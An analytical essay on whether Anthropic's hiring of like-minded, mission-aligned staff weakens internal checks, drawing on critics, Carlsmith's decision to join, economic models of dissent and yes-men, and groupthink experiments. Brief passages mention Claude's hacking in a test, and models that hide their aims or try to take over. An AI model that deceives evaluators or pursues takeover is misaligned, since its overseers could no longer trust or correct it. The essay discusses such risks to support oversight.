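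A sincere employee could come to excuse almost any misconduct that helped Anthropic keep its lead. The employee might believe that keeping the company at the frontier lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average. Compared with that, a misleading remark to an investor or an aggressive lobbying campaign would look trivial.

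The same calculation counts just as strongly against Anthropic if its work raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, for instance by speeding up the race. People who believe in the danger will see enormous stakes whether Anthropic raises the risk or lowers it, but only those who also accept its strategy will conclude that the company may do whatever keeps it ahead. Gurley's argument therefore gives a reason to worry about hiring people because they agree with the strategy, and much less reason to worry about hiring people who are afraid of AI.

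It also shows only what a mission could excuse. Finding out whether Anthropic's leaders reason like this requires looking at how they answer particular complaints. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, describes such an exchange from October 2026. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies as a safety advocate, had listed nine things that he thought fit poorly with Anthropic's image. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

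Amodei replied that many of these followed from the race to the top, a strategy that works far better if the company practising it is at the frontier. That is the pattern Gurley describes, since almost anything that keeps Anthropic at the frontier could be defended the same way. But Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better. Two were a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfigured test rather than on the model's goals, and a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws. The third was the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", although his own defence of the strategy comes close to saying the same thing.

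He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The Information reported an internal dispute over the filters that screened Claude's conversations for bioweapons. They were expensive and often blocked harmless requests, but Amodei insisted on keeping them when the finance team complained about profit margins. He would have had no reason to do so if the mission were an excuse for anything profitable. Mowshowitz accepts that such steps were costly, but thinks other considerations compelled the company to take several of them.

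The same profile contains an example that supports Gurley's side. Amodei has written that democracies should use AI against autocracies, yet Anthropic took investment from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. He told staff that a company could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. The internal message was candid and employees could challenge it, but the same reasoning would justify taking money from many other investors.

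### Commitments that people relied on

Some critics in the effective altruism movement, which supplied many of Anthropic's early staff, address employees directly. They say Amodei gave investors and recruits the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capability and would publicly release only models that rivals had already matched. They name Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early funder of Anthropic, among those who took this as a commitment. Anthropic later released models it described as the most capable available. The critics conclude that employees should not rely on the leaders' promises, and should treat Anthropic as an ordinary AI company unless it adopts much stronger governance.

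Carlsmith accepts part of this. He writes that there is at least some evidence that early investors got such an impression, and that if Anthropic made and broke a commitment, people should trust its other safety commitments less. But he thinks the company took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests its reluctance was real. In his view, benefiting from a genuine reluctance that later gave way is different from breaking a promise.

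The distinction matters when judging Amodei's honesty, but it matters less to an employee who joined because of what he seemed to have promised, since the company pushed the frontier either way. Employees who want to hold leaders to their word need a commitment definite enough to break. If they relied only on an impression, they can't show that a leader broke a promise when the company changes course.

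Written rules help only while they remain in force. The Information's profile quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that the company rolled back a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Carlsmith, writing before that change, thought earlier revisions might be reasonable but said they showed the limits of voluntary policies, especially as competition grew. Amodei defends the latest revision as necessary flexibility. He and his critics disagree about whether a safety commitment should still bind a company when its rivals have made none and the commitment is hardest to keep.

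The critics also explain why intelligent employees might miss the problem. A person close to Amodei told The Information that staff can argue with him on Slack and get a good-faith reply as a peer. But if frank conversations also wrongly reassured investors, then an employee's satisfaction with an answer is weak evidence that the answer was reliable. An employee could guard against this by writing down Amodei's predictions and checking them a year later.

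Carlsmith himself found it bad, without qualification, that Anthropic used to have secret agreements that stopped departing staff from disparaging it. The company has since abandoned the practice and no longer enforces the old agreements. While they were in force, people deciding whether to join were less likely to hear from those who had left unhappy.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith gives the fullest public defence of working at Anthropic, and it depends less on trusting the company than one might expect. He thinks a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't easily do. It can study its own models and publish the results, show rivals good ways of testing for danger, support regulation from a position of authority, and raise the alarm credibly. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and he tentatively believes their value outweighs the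 company's contribution to the race.

He adds two caveats to this estimate. He distrusts any forecast that Anthropic will do such things when they would badly hurt the company. And although a world without Anthropic seems worse to him, he notes that the comparison has to consider what its current staff would be doing instead. Some might be making other companies safer or working for a regulator.

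He might still work at Anthropic even if he thought it did more harm than good, provided that his own work there did good. He concedes that employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but says some jobs push in a better direction than the organisation as a whole. Many people at Anthropic could say this about their own jobs. A safety researcher could point to safer models, and a lawyer could point to better contracts. If every employee asks only whether their own job does good, none of them has to decide whether the company should exist.

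Carlsmith also sees little justification for building superintelligence other than the fear that somebody else will. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the danger. His case for Anthropic's work therefore relies on the same belief about rivals that Coxon blames for the race.

One reader wrote that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused him of straining to justify a job that he knew deep down to be wrong. Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. The critic's more substantial point was that Carlsmith could have worked as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith had given reasons for not leaving restraint entirely to outsiders. He thinks that people must also learn how to make AI safe, since a pause would mainly give them time for that work, and that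 companies can themselves promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He declined to explain how he had compared the job with his other options, so readers can't check the comparison on which the critic's objection depends.

Carlsmith's list of concessions does not settle whether he was rationalising. Someone looking for excuses would usually play down the objections, and he stated them at length, but a person can also describe every objection to a choice and feel that admitting them has answered them. His arrangements for the job are better evidence. He can publish freely on AI without Anthropic's approval, except when writing about his own work there, and he said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wanted. That condition is definite enough for him to notice if it fails. It protects his independence as a writer, but it does not specify what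 the company would have to do to make him resign.

He had also heard that Anthropic's culture suffered from groupthink and overconfidence about how far the company would put safety before profit, and that its leaders contributed to this. He said this was hard to judge from outside and that he would see for himself once he was there.

### Motivated reasoning

Many of these criticisms suggest that staff believe in Anthropic because believing suits them. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants to be true. Under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter asked why Carlsmith would accept any shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. The Anthropic employee in that discussion said that shares barely affected their own judgement. Another commenter objected that people are not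 aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence of not having one.

The first commenter then made the charge more precise, arguing that it will seldom be obvious that a single decision puts humanity at risk, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. On this account, employees could endanger humanity without ever knowingly choosing money over human survival, just by finding the reassuring reading of an unclear test result slightly more convincing each time.

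Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and was greatest for leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later. He mentioned the good he could do by donating the money, but also security, freedom and the possibility of raising children. He noted that salaries can bias employees too, since they may avoid making trouble to protect their pay. He worried that the company might be something of an echo chamber, and that people readily absorb the views of those around them.

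None of this shows that the strategy is wrong. People can have a strong interest in believing something true, as a doctor does in believing that medicine works, but that interest affects how much we should learn from their opinion. The critics have interests too, and Carson's remark that Amodei's opponents are envious is not evidence either way on whether Anthropic is engaged in regulatory capture.

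Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks Anthropic's strategy is equally likely to be right or wrong. A disinterested expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were right and 20% if it were wrong, so the expert's endorsement should raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to 80%. An employee with money and friendships at stake would endorse it 98% of the time if it were right and 80% if it were wrong, so the employee's endorsement should raise the outsider's confidence only to about 55% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80)). But if the same employee says the strategy is wrong, the outsider's confidence should fall to about 9% (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20)).

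Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is stronger evidence than his assurance that it is trying its best. Coxon left before any of his shares had vested, so he had no stake in making Anthropic's technology sound powerful, and we can set aside the suspicion that his warning was marketing. His statement that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals is more believable because, as a critic, he had no reason to volunteer it, although it covers only what he saw in four months.

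Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so few people have a stronger personal interest in thinking well of the company. In the interview reproduced under Carlsmith's post, he argued that even an extremely capable model gives no good reason to pause if there is a strong enough case that it is not trying to take over the world. Outsiders can examine that argument without trusting him, by asking who decides that the case is strong enough and whether the company could recognise a model that was hiding its aims. But he is also confident that Anthropic would judge such a case well, and his personal interest is a good reason to look for other evidence of that.

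Selective hiring further reduces how much an outsider can learn from employees' agreement. If ten employees with a personal stake endorsed the strategy independently, at the rates in the example, the outsider's confidence should rise from 50% to about 88%. If the company hired all ten because they already accepted the strategy, their agreement mostly reflects the hiring, and the tenth endorsement adds almost nothing to the first.

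### Anthropic and other safety researchers

Staff could correct for one another's biases by listening to people outside the company, but some of those people no longer regard Anthropic as an ally. Steven Adler once worked on safety at OpenAI and later helped found Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for the industry. He told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many of the researchers he knows think Anthropic is more likely than any other company to get everyone killed.

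Adler gave no figures, and the researchers he knows may not be typical. The second claim doesn't mean that Anthropic is the least careful company. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be fatal whoever builds it should most fear the company most likely to build it first, and would fear Anthropic more as its models improved. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had sought a race to the top and remained true to its vision. That answer relies on the premise that careful development can succeed, which researchers with this view dispute.

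Nate Soares, who has known Amodei for more than a decade and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, finds it telling that Amodei could engage with the arguments about extinction and still start an AI company. The Information reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Soares's remark is about Amodei's character, and it will persuade only people who already think starting the company was a mistake. Amodei could say that a 25% risk is why he wanted careful people to build AI.

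The split could make Anthropic's staff more alike even if the company didn't change how it interviews. Most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. If researchers who fear AI now increasingly reject the company's strategy, fewer of them will apply, and the safety-minded people who still do will be those who accept it. Carlsmith worried that with so many safety researchers already at Anthropic, the field could become more uniform and less willing to criticise the company. He joined anyway, and said he would make a conscious effort to keep talking to people with other views. That will be harder if those people come to see his employer as the main threat.

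## Economic models of like-minded staff

Economists have modeled how a company's decisions should change as its staff come to think more alike. The models have a leader and a few subordinates who differ in their beliefs or aims. None of them is about Anthropic. They can show that an argument is logically consistent and which assumptions it depends on, but not whether those assumptions are true of Anthropic.

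### What shared beliefs buy

In *Culture Clash*, Van den Steen (2010) treats a company's culture as the beliefs and values its members share. He finds that leaders of like-minded staff delegate more and monitor less. The staff are more satisfied, put more effort into carrying out decisions, coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time lobbying for influence. They also experiment less and gather less information.

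A much simpler set-up than his shows why agreement encourages delegation. A leader must choose between courses A and B, and believes that A is right with probability ν, which is above one half. Deciding personally takes time that is worth k to her, measured as a chance of success. If she delegates, the employee will share her view with probability h and choose A, or disagree and choose B. She should delegate when

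(1 − h)(2ν − 1) < k.

The left side is the loss she expects from delegating, which is the chance that the employee disagrees multiplied by how much worse she thinks B is. Suppose she is 90% sure of A. If half her employees disagree with her, delegating lowers her estimate of success by 40 percentage points. If 5% disagree, the drop is only 4 points, and she can hand over the decision and do something else.

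That calculation uses the leader's own confidence in A. For an outsider who thinks A and B equally likely to be right, ν is one half and the left side is zero, so agreement among the staff does not improve the choice. Van den Steen reaches a related conclusion in an earlier paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*. People prefer colleagues who share their beliefs because such colleagues "will do the right thing", and beliefs converge further as colleagues learn together. From an outsider's point of view, companies on average invest too much in shared beliefs.

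Anthropic has grown too fast for its founders to watch everyone, so it needs to delegate. A leader who trusts a researcher's judgement may let the researcher decide whether a model has passed its safety tests, which gives the researcher real power. Shared beliefs could therefore strengthen an internal check on how Anthropic carries out its strategy. But it matters which beliefs the staff share, because leaders could trust people who agree with them only about risk to run safety tests, while still deciding themselves whether to train the next model.

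### Why a doubter looks harder

Like-minded staff gather less information partly because they have nobody to persuade. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a leader and an adviser who both want a decision that fits the facts but start with different opinions about what the facts are. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence and then whether to disclose it, but can't fake it. The leader can't pay the adviser for results.

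Suppose first that the leader sees whatever the adviser finds. The adviser's gain from finding evidence is then

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + [µ² − (1 − ρ)²µ²].

σ₀² is the uncertainty before the evidence arrives, and σ̃² is the uncertainty that remains after it. µ is the size of the initial disagreement, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the evidence deserves relative to prior opinion. The first part is what any adviser gains by knowing more, and the part in square brackets is the gain from persuasion. Without evidence, the adviser thinks the leader's decision is off by µ, and with evidence the gap shrinks to (1 − ρ)µ. For a like-minded adviser, µ is zero, so the gain from persuasion is also zero.

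If the initial uncertainty is 1 and ρ is one half, a like-minded adviser gains 0.5 from finding evidence. An adviser whose disagreement, µ, is 1 gains 1.25, and so has two and a half times as much reason to look. Mild disagreement adds much less, because the gain rises with the square of µ. An adviser with a µ of 0.2 gains only 0.53.

In the economic model, advisers who disagree with the leader also hide evidence. They conceal what is moderately unwelcome to their own side but disclose the strongest contrary evidence, because when the evidence is that strong, even they want the leader to change course. The leader allows for this and takes a known doubter's silence as a sign that the evidence went against the doubter's view. If a researcher who suspected that a new AI model was hiding its aims reported nothing after a month of testing, the leaders would be somewhat reassured. A researcher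 who foresees this has a further reason to work hard to find evidence to show them.

Che and Kartik prove that a leader who can choose among advisers with many different opinions should pick one who disagrees at least slightly. When the disagreement is small, the adviser hides very little evidence, and the adviser's extra effort is worth more to the leader than the evidence lost.

The result concerns advisers who disagree with the leader's forecasts. An adviser who accepts those forecasts but wants a different outcome doesn't expect new evidence to win the leader over. If the findings are public, that adviser has no more reason to look for evidence than a like-minded one. Anthropic's interview question about its shares becoming worthless is about what candidates want, so it would not by itself bring in anyone who expects the race to the top to fail.

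Delegation also removes the benefit. If the leader in the example lets the adviser decide, the adviser's gain from evidence falls from 1.25 to 0.5, because the adviser can act on their own opinion without convincing anybody. A leader who wants doubters to keep looking should keep the decision and be willing to change it in response to evidence. If Anthropic's leaders had made up their minds about building the next model, a doubter would have no reason to look for evidence to persuade them.

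Weak evidence has nearly the same effect on an adviser's incentive to investigate as a stubborn leader. If ρ falls from one half to one tenth, the gain to an adviser whose µ is 1 drops from 1.25 to 0.29. Someone at Anthropic who doubts a safety test can run a better one, but someone who doubts that China would keep racing if Anthropic stopped could look for years without finding anything that would move the leaders much. Doubters therefore have the least reason to investigate whether China would keep racing, which is the premise Anthropic's staff are worst placed to check.

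### Leaders who need reluctant staff

People who never give advice can still influence a leader who needs them to carry out the decision. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an informed decision maker who selects a project and an implementer who carries it out. Each has a favourite project, and dissent means their favourites differ.

Invented numbers show how this can discipline a leader. Suppose the leader gets extra satisfaction b from pursuing project A, whatever the evidence. Let π_A and π_B be the chances that each project succeeds with full effort, and let e be the effort that staff will put into A compared with B. The leader picks A when

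e(π_A + b) > π_B.

Suppose the evidence favours B, with a 60% chance of success against 40% for A, and b is 0.3. If staff work equally hard on either project, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6, so the leader chooses A against the evidence. If staff dislike A and put only 70% effort into it, A scores 0.49 and the leader chooses B. If the evidence favours A by the same margin, A scores 0.63 against 0.4 for B, so the leader still chooses A. Reluctant staff therefore improve the leader's choice when B is the better project, but when A is better they slow the work by giving only 70% of the effort that enthusiasts would.

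Landier and colleagues identify another benefit. When staff know that the leader needed good reasons to overcome their reluctance about A, they can infer from the choice of A that the evidence for it is strong. Enthusiastic staff can infer less, because their leader would choose A more readily.

For Anthropic, project A could be training a more capable model now, and project B could be spending the same months on safety research. If engineers would train the model eagerly whatever the safety results, the leaders can ignore those results without losing any of the engineers' effort. The argument assumes that leaders cannot replace reluctant engineers with keen ones, which is harder to believe of a company that thousands of people want to join. It also assumes that the reluctant engineers would do good work on something else, because a person who objected to everything Anthropic builds would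 give it no reason to choose one model over another.

### Withholding work

*The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2009) studies a check on leaders that can work even when they and their staff agree about the facts. In his summary of the work, *Internal Governance of Firms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009), Rajan describes a partnership between an old chief executive who is about to retire and a young manager who will take over. The executive could enrich himself at the company's expense, and shareholders are too scattered to stop him. But he needs the manager's contribution today, and the manager will withdraw it if the company won't be worth inheriting.

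We can write the manager's choice simply. If F is what the company's future is worth to the manager, x is how much of that value the executive destroys, and c is the cost of the manager's effort, the manager keeps working only while

F − x > c.

If the future is worth 10 and the manager will make the effort only while it is worth at least 6, the executive can destroy up to 4 before losing the manager's help. The check limits the damage without preventing it, and a careful executive will destroy almost 4.

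Anthropic looks well suited to this check, since its outside shareholders have little power and its staff care about the company's future for moral and financial reasons. But strong commitment can also weaken the check. If believers value the company's future at 20 instead of 10, the leaders can destroy up to 14 of that value before the staff stop working. Staff who consider Anthropic humanity's best hope might tolerate a lot to keep it going.

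Believers become a stronger check only when they think a decision damages the mission. An employee who saw a skipped safety test as a betrayal of Anthropic's mission would count x as very large, and might refuse to work on the model. An employee who agreed that the company had to skip the test to stay ahead of less careful rivals would count x as small, or even as a gain. The difference comes from whether they agree with the company's strategy.

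In an earlier draft, Acharya, Myers and Rajan (2008) found that this kind of governance seems to work best when both top managers and their subordinates are important to the value the company creates. Anthropic's leaders need its researchers now. But if the company succeeds in using AI to build better AI, it may need fewer researchers, and those who remain could have less leverage when they threaten to withdraw their work. Staff who want to use that leverage to influence the decision to automate research may have to do so before the automation works.

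The model also assumes a selfish leader with a short horizon. Anthropic's critics more often accuse its leaders of being sincerely wrong, and staff who share a leader's sincere mistake have no reason to stop working. Evidence from other companies is broadly consistent with the general idea that subordinates can check a leader. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) found lower profitability at companies where fewer top executives had joined before the chief executive was appointed.

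### Saying yes without believing it

A staff that sounds unanimous may contain many people who privately disagree. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how ordinary performance reviews can produce this apparent agreement. A manager wants a worker to investigate something but can't measure the worker's effort, so the manager judges the worker's report subjectively. If the manager rewards reports that match the manager's own information, the worker gains by guessing what the manager thinks and adjusting the report towards it.

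In a simplified version, a worker who has found x, and expects the manager to believe m, will report

r = (km + hx) / (k + h),

where k is how strongly pay depends on matching the manager and h is how much the worker dislikes misreporting. Suppose a safety researcher puts the chance that a test missed something dangerous at 40%, and expects the manager to put it at 10%. If k and h are equal, the researcher reports 25%. If pay doesn't depend on the manager's opinion, k is zero and the researcher reports 40%. This helps explain Prendergast's conclusion that companies may do better without incentive contracts, because workers then stay honest.

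His argument implies that hiring believers can reduce the pressure to conform. That pressure arises because the company motivates staff by basing their pay partly on managers' opinions. If staff work hard because they care about the mission, the company can give those opinions less weight, and staff have less to gain by echoing their managers.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue against Prendergast that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honest reports. If they are right, yes-men are a sign of badly designed rewards, and leaders could fix the problem without hiring believers.

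The workers in Prendergast's model still know what they think, so they should say it when they are anonymous. If Anthropic asked staff the same question about its strategy in a signed survey and an anonymous one, and the anonymous answers were much more critical, people would be conforming without believing. If both sets of answers were equally favourable, that explanation would be much weaker. But staff could still be fooling themselves, which an anonymous survey wouldn't reveal.

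### How denial spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models people who fool themselves. Everyone in a joint project receives the same news, which may be good or bad. After bad news, each person either accepts it or explains it away, then decides whether to keep working on the project. Explaining it away feels better because people enjoy looking forward to success, but it leads them to put effort into something they should drop. Nobody in the model has private information, so people are not following a colleague who might know more.

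Let θ_H be what a person's effort is worth to the project when the news is good, and θ_L what it is worth when the news is bad. The share of each person's result that depends on other people's efforts is 1 − α. Realism and denial can each sustain themselves in the same group if

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

The left side is the pull of denial that each person feels regardless of what the others do. The right side is the harm the others do by pressing on after bad news, which is positive only when θ_L is negative, meaning that pressing on makes things worse. If your colleagues accept the bad news and stop, the truth is unpleasant but bearable, so you can accept it too. If they carry on, accepting the truth also means accepting the damage they are about to do to you, so you have more reason to deny it, and so do they. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

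Suppose good news has an 80% chance, θ_H is 1 and θ_L is −1. The condition becomes 0.4 < 1 − α, so collective denial can sustain itself once more than 40% of each person's result depends on the others. If pressing on would do twice as much harm, the threshold falls to 30%. Even then, the outcome depends on how much people value hope. Whatever their colleagues do, people who value it very little stay realistic and people who value it greatly fall into denial. Only a group between these extremes could go either way.

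When pressing on is still useful after bad news, θ_L is positive and denial limits itself, because your colleagues' optimism improves your prospects and makes it easier for you to be realistic. Bénabou calls this useful kind of shared optimism group morale. If a team at Anthropic overrates its chances of building a better test for deception, it may work harder and lose little if it fails. But a company that overrates the case for building superintelligence could help to kill everyone.

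Anthropic's staff openly say that AI could cause human extinction, so they are not in denial about that risk. They would find it hardest to accept that their own work makes extinction more likely. If that were true, θ_L would be extremely negative and each person's fate would depend almost entirely on what others did. Resigning wouldn't protect them much, because someone who leaves Anthropic remains exposed to whatever AI it builds. Bénabou mentions climate change as a problem with the same structure, since one person can do little to change the outcome.

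Money can bind people in the same way. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and that most never moved the money out, although they could have at nearly any point before the company collapsed. This suggests many of them believed in Enron to the end. Keeping stock in a company that failed to warn you is much weaker evidence of bad faith than selling it while telling others to buy.

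Hiring believers makes collective denial easier in this model, because people who expect good news have more hope to protect. In the example, raising q from 80% to 90% lowers the threshold from 40% to 20%. But leaders may matter more than recruits. Bénabou shows that when a leader's mistakes hurt subordinates much more than theirs hurt the leader, subordinates tend to follow the leader into realism or denial and have little effect on the leader's attitude. If that describes Anthropic, its staff would follow Amodei in facing or denying bad news about the strategy, so they would be a poor check on him if he were in denial.

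Once people have committed to a project, they may refuse to hear a colleague who raises the bad news again. Bénabou therefore argues for protecting dissent in advance, for example with whistleblower protections or an appointed devil's advocate. If people expect the truth to come out anyway, they gain less by ignoring it. Anthropic's anonymous feedback forums could work this way, but only if leaders can't easily ignore what staff post there.

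Much depends on whether people really choose comforting beliefs. In experiments that Bénabou cites, people underreacted to bad news about how their intelligence ranked against others'. But he notes that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of thinking across a whole company. His evidence about organisations comes mostly from case studies and official inquiries, such as those into NASA's shuttle disasters, and hindsight makes missed warnings easier to find.

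### Eleven reviewers and one premise

Honest, hard-working people who speak freely can still fail as a group if they all rely on the same mistaken belief. Suppose eleven reviewers vote on whether a model is safe to release, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 92% of the time, because the vote fails only when at least six reviewers are wrong.

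Now suppose all eleven assume that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, and this assumption has an 80% chance of being true. They judge as well as before if it is true and are all wrong if it is false, so the majority's accuracy falls from 92% to about 74% (0.80 × 0.92). Adding reviewers pushes the 92% towards 100%, but it can't raise the majority's overall accuracy above 80%.

Part of that fall occurs because each reviewer is now right only 56% of the time (0.80 × 0.70). For comparison, the last row of the table shows independent reviewers who are also right 56% of the time.

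| | 1 reviewer | 11 reviewers | 101 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 70% | 92% | almost 100% |
| Sharing a premise that is true 80% of the time | 56% | 74% | 80% |
| Independent, each right 56% of the time | 56% | 66% | 89% |

Eleven reviewers who share the premise do better than eleven independent reviewers of the same individual quality, 74% against 66%. With 101 reviewers, the independent group does better, because it keeps improving with size while the like-minded group has reached its ceiling. A small like-minded team may therefore judge quite well, but agreement among thousands of like-minded employees is barely stronger evidence than agreement among a few dozen.

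Having a few doubters vote would not fix this. Suppose six of the eleven reject the premise and are each right 70% of the time, whether or not it is true. When the premise is false, all six must be right to outvote the other five, which happens about 12% of the time. The group's overall accuracy rises only from 74% to 76%.

Suppose a twelfth employee tests the premise, detects half of the cases in which it is false and never raises a false alarm. If the eleven reviewers listen to the warning and then judge as well as they did before, their accuracy rises to about 83%, which no number of extra believers could achieve. A doubter may be the better choice for this job because, in Che and Kartik's model, a doubter would look harder. But Bénabou's model gives reason to worry that the other eleven would not listen.

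### Executing a plan and questioning it

Together, the models imply that like-minded staff are better suited to carrying out a plan, because they need less supervision and put in more effort. They are also better suited to enforcing a standard that everyone already accepts. If all of Anthropic's engineers believe that no model should ship before it passes a particular test, any of them can notice a breach and expect colleagues to support an objection.

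*Birds of a Feather* (Li and Van den Steen, 2020) also finds that shared beliefs create social norms, which people may enforce even when they privately disagree. People can't see what their colleagues believe, so they judge one another by their actions. An engineer who thinks the test is useless might still report someone who skipped it, because staying silent could make the engineer look like an unbeliever.

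That pressure will support whatever norm the group has, including an unspoken rule against suggesting that Anthropic should stop building. It also gives staff little protection against leaders who change the rules. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could no longer accuse anyone of breaking it. They could still have objected to the change, but only by questioning the strategic reasoning behind it.

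In these models, like-minded staff are poorly suited to testing a plan's premises. Believers have less reason to look for contrary evidence and more reason to explain it away, and voting cannot correct a mistake they share. A company could still hire believers for most of its work and put some doubters where they can examine the evidence and get an answer from leaders who might change their minds. The models do not account for how hard it is to be a doubter in a meeting where everyone else has already agreed.

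## Experiments on cohesive groups and dissent

Psychologists have studied such meetings since the early 1970s, when Irving Janis proposed that close-knit groups can make disastrous decisions because their members want to agree. He called this groupthink. Carlsmith had heard the word applied to Anthropic before he joined. People now use it more broadly than Janis did, for almost any organisation whose staff think alike. Parts of his theory have held up poorly when tested.

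### Janis's theory

In groupthink, a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its members' appraisal of the alternatives. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lists the other conditions that, in his theory, make it likely. Some are organisational: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical way of deciding, and its members share a background and ideology. The others are pressures on the group. It faces an outside threat and sees little hope of a better solution than its leader's, or it has lost confidence after a failure, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

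Several of these conditions seem to apply to Anthropic. Mission-aligned hiring makes a shared ideology more likely. An employee who thinks reckless rivals will otherwise build superintelligence first also faces an outside threat, and has little hope of a better plan than Amodei's. Isolation fits much less well, since Anthropic's staff can read fierce criticism of their employer every day.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted, stereotype their opponents, press dissenters to conform, censor themselves and assume that everyone agrees. Some also become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers too few options, overlooks the risks of the one it prefers and makes no contingency plans. To counter these symptoms, Janis recommended that leaders hold back their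 own preferences and invite objections, that outside experts challenge the group, and that members hold a "second-chance" meeting before committing to a decision.

Janis based his theory on a handful of American policy decisions. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that he began with four failures: the neglected defence of Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added Watergate.

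Janis chose the failures because of their outcomes, which weakens his evidence. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the group made it badly. A researcher who searches the records of a fiasco for suppressed doubts will probably find some, but may never learn how often doubts were equally suppressed before a success.

McCauley's later reanalysis of eight historical decisions, described by Esser and by Aldag and Fuller, found high cohesion and an outside threat in all eight. Two of those decisions were good, so neither condition distinguished good decisions from bad. Two other researchers studied the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. They found five of Janis's seven conditions for groupthink but none of its symptoms. The other two conditions were absent, since no leader pushed a favourite option and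 the jury followed a methodical procedure.

Researchers also disagreed about what cohesion was. Raven, who studied the Watergate cover-up, thought that Nixon's aides did not much like one another but desperately wanted to belong to the group. Janis replied that the five men who mattered were on good terms. If Raven was right, we can learn little about the risk of groupthink at Anthropic from how friendly its staff are with one another, and we should ask how much they would mind losing their place in the group.

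McCauley also asked whether people in these groups believed what they said, a question that bears on Anthropic. In two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, he found that some members agreed in public while privately doubting the plan. In the other four, members had come to accept the group's view. Prendergast's yes-men resemble the members who hid their doubts, and Bénabou's deniers resemble those who came to accept the group's view.

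### Cohesion and threat in the laboratory

By 1992, psychologists had run six experiments that varied several of Janis's conditions at once, and none had shown that the conditions led to worse decisions. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues suspected that the earlier groups had been neither cohesive nor threatened in the sense Janis meant. Students solving an imaginary school crisis, for example, are not threatened, because they have nothing to lose by getting it wrong.

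Researchers put 180 undergraduates into groups of three and asked what a factory should do about Joe, an ageing worker whose unfinished work kept piling up. Most groups are drawn to removing Joe, a solution that scored 3 out of 7. Rotating the workers every hour, which kept the work from piling up, scored 7.

To make some groups cohesive, the experimenters gave them group names to wear and had them spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To threaten some groups, the experimenters set up a video camera and said they would use recordings of badly functioning groups as training material on campus and in companies. The average scores were as follows.

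| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups that were not under threat made fairly good decisions, and so did threatened groups that were not cohesive. Groups that were both cohesive and threatened did about as badly as groups that were neither. These results give some support to Janis, but the difference between cohesive groups with and without threat (3.40 against 2.39) was not statistically significant, and with about 15 groups in each condition it could easily have been due to chance.

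A more awkward problem was that members of the supposedly cohesive groups did not rate their groups as more cohesive than members of the other groups did. Turner and colleagues therefore repeated the name tags and lists with 72 more students, using two established questionnaires as well as their own. The established questionnaires showed a clear difference, but their own again showed none.

In the third experiment, the researchers made 123 students cohesive in the same way, again in groups of three. Groups under threat scored 2.17 and groups without it scored 3.66. A third set of groups faced the threat while music played in the background, and the experimenters warned them that the music would probably hurt their performance. These groups scored 3.68. The music gave them an excuse for doing badly but was itself harmless, since it had made no difference in a trial with 40 other groups.

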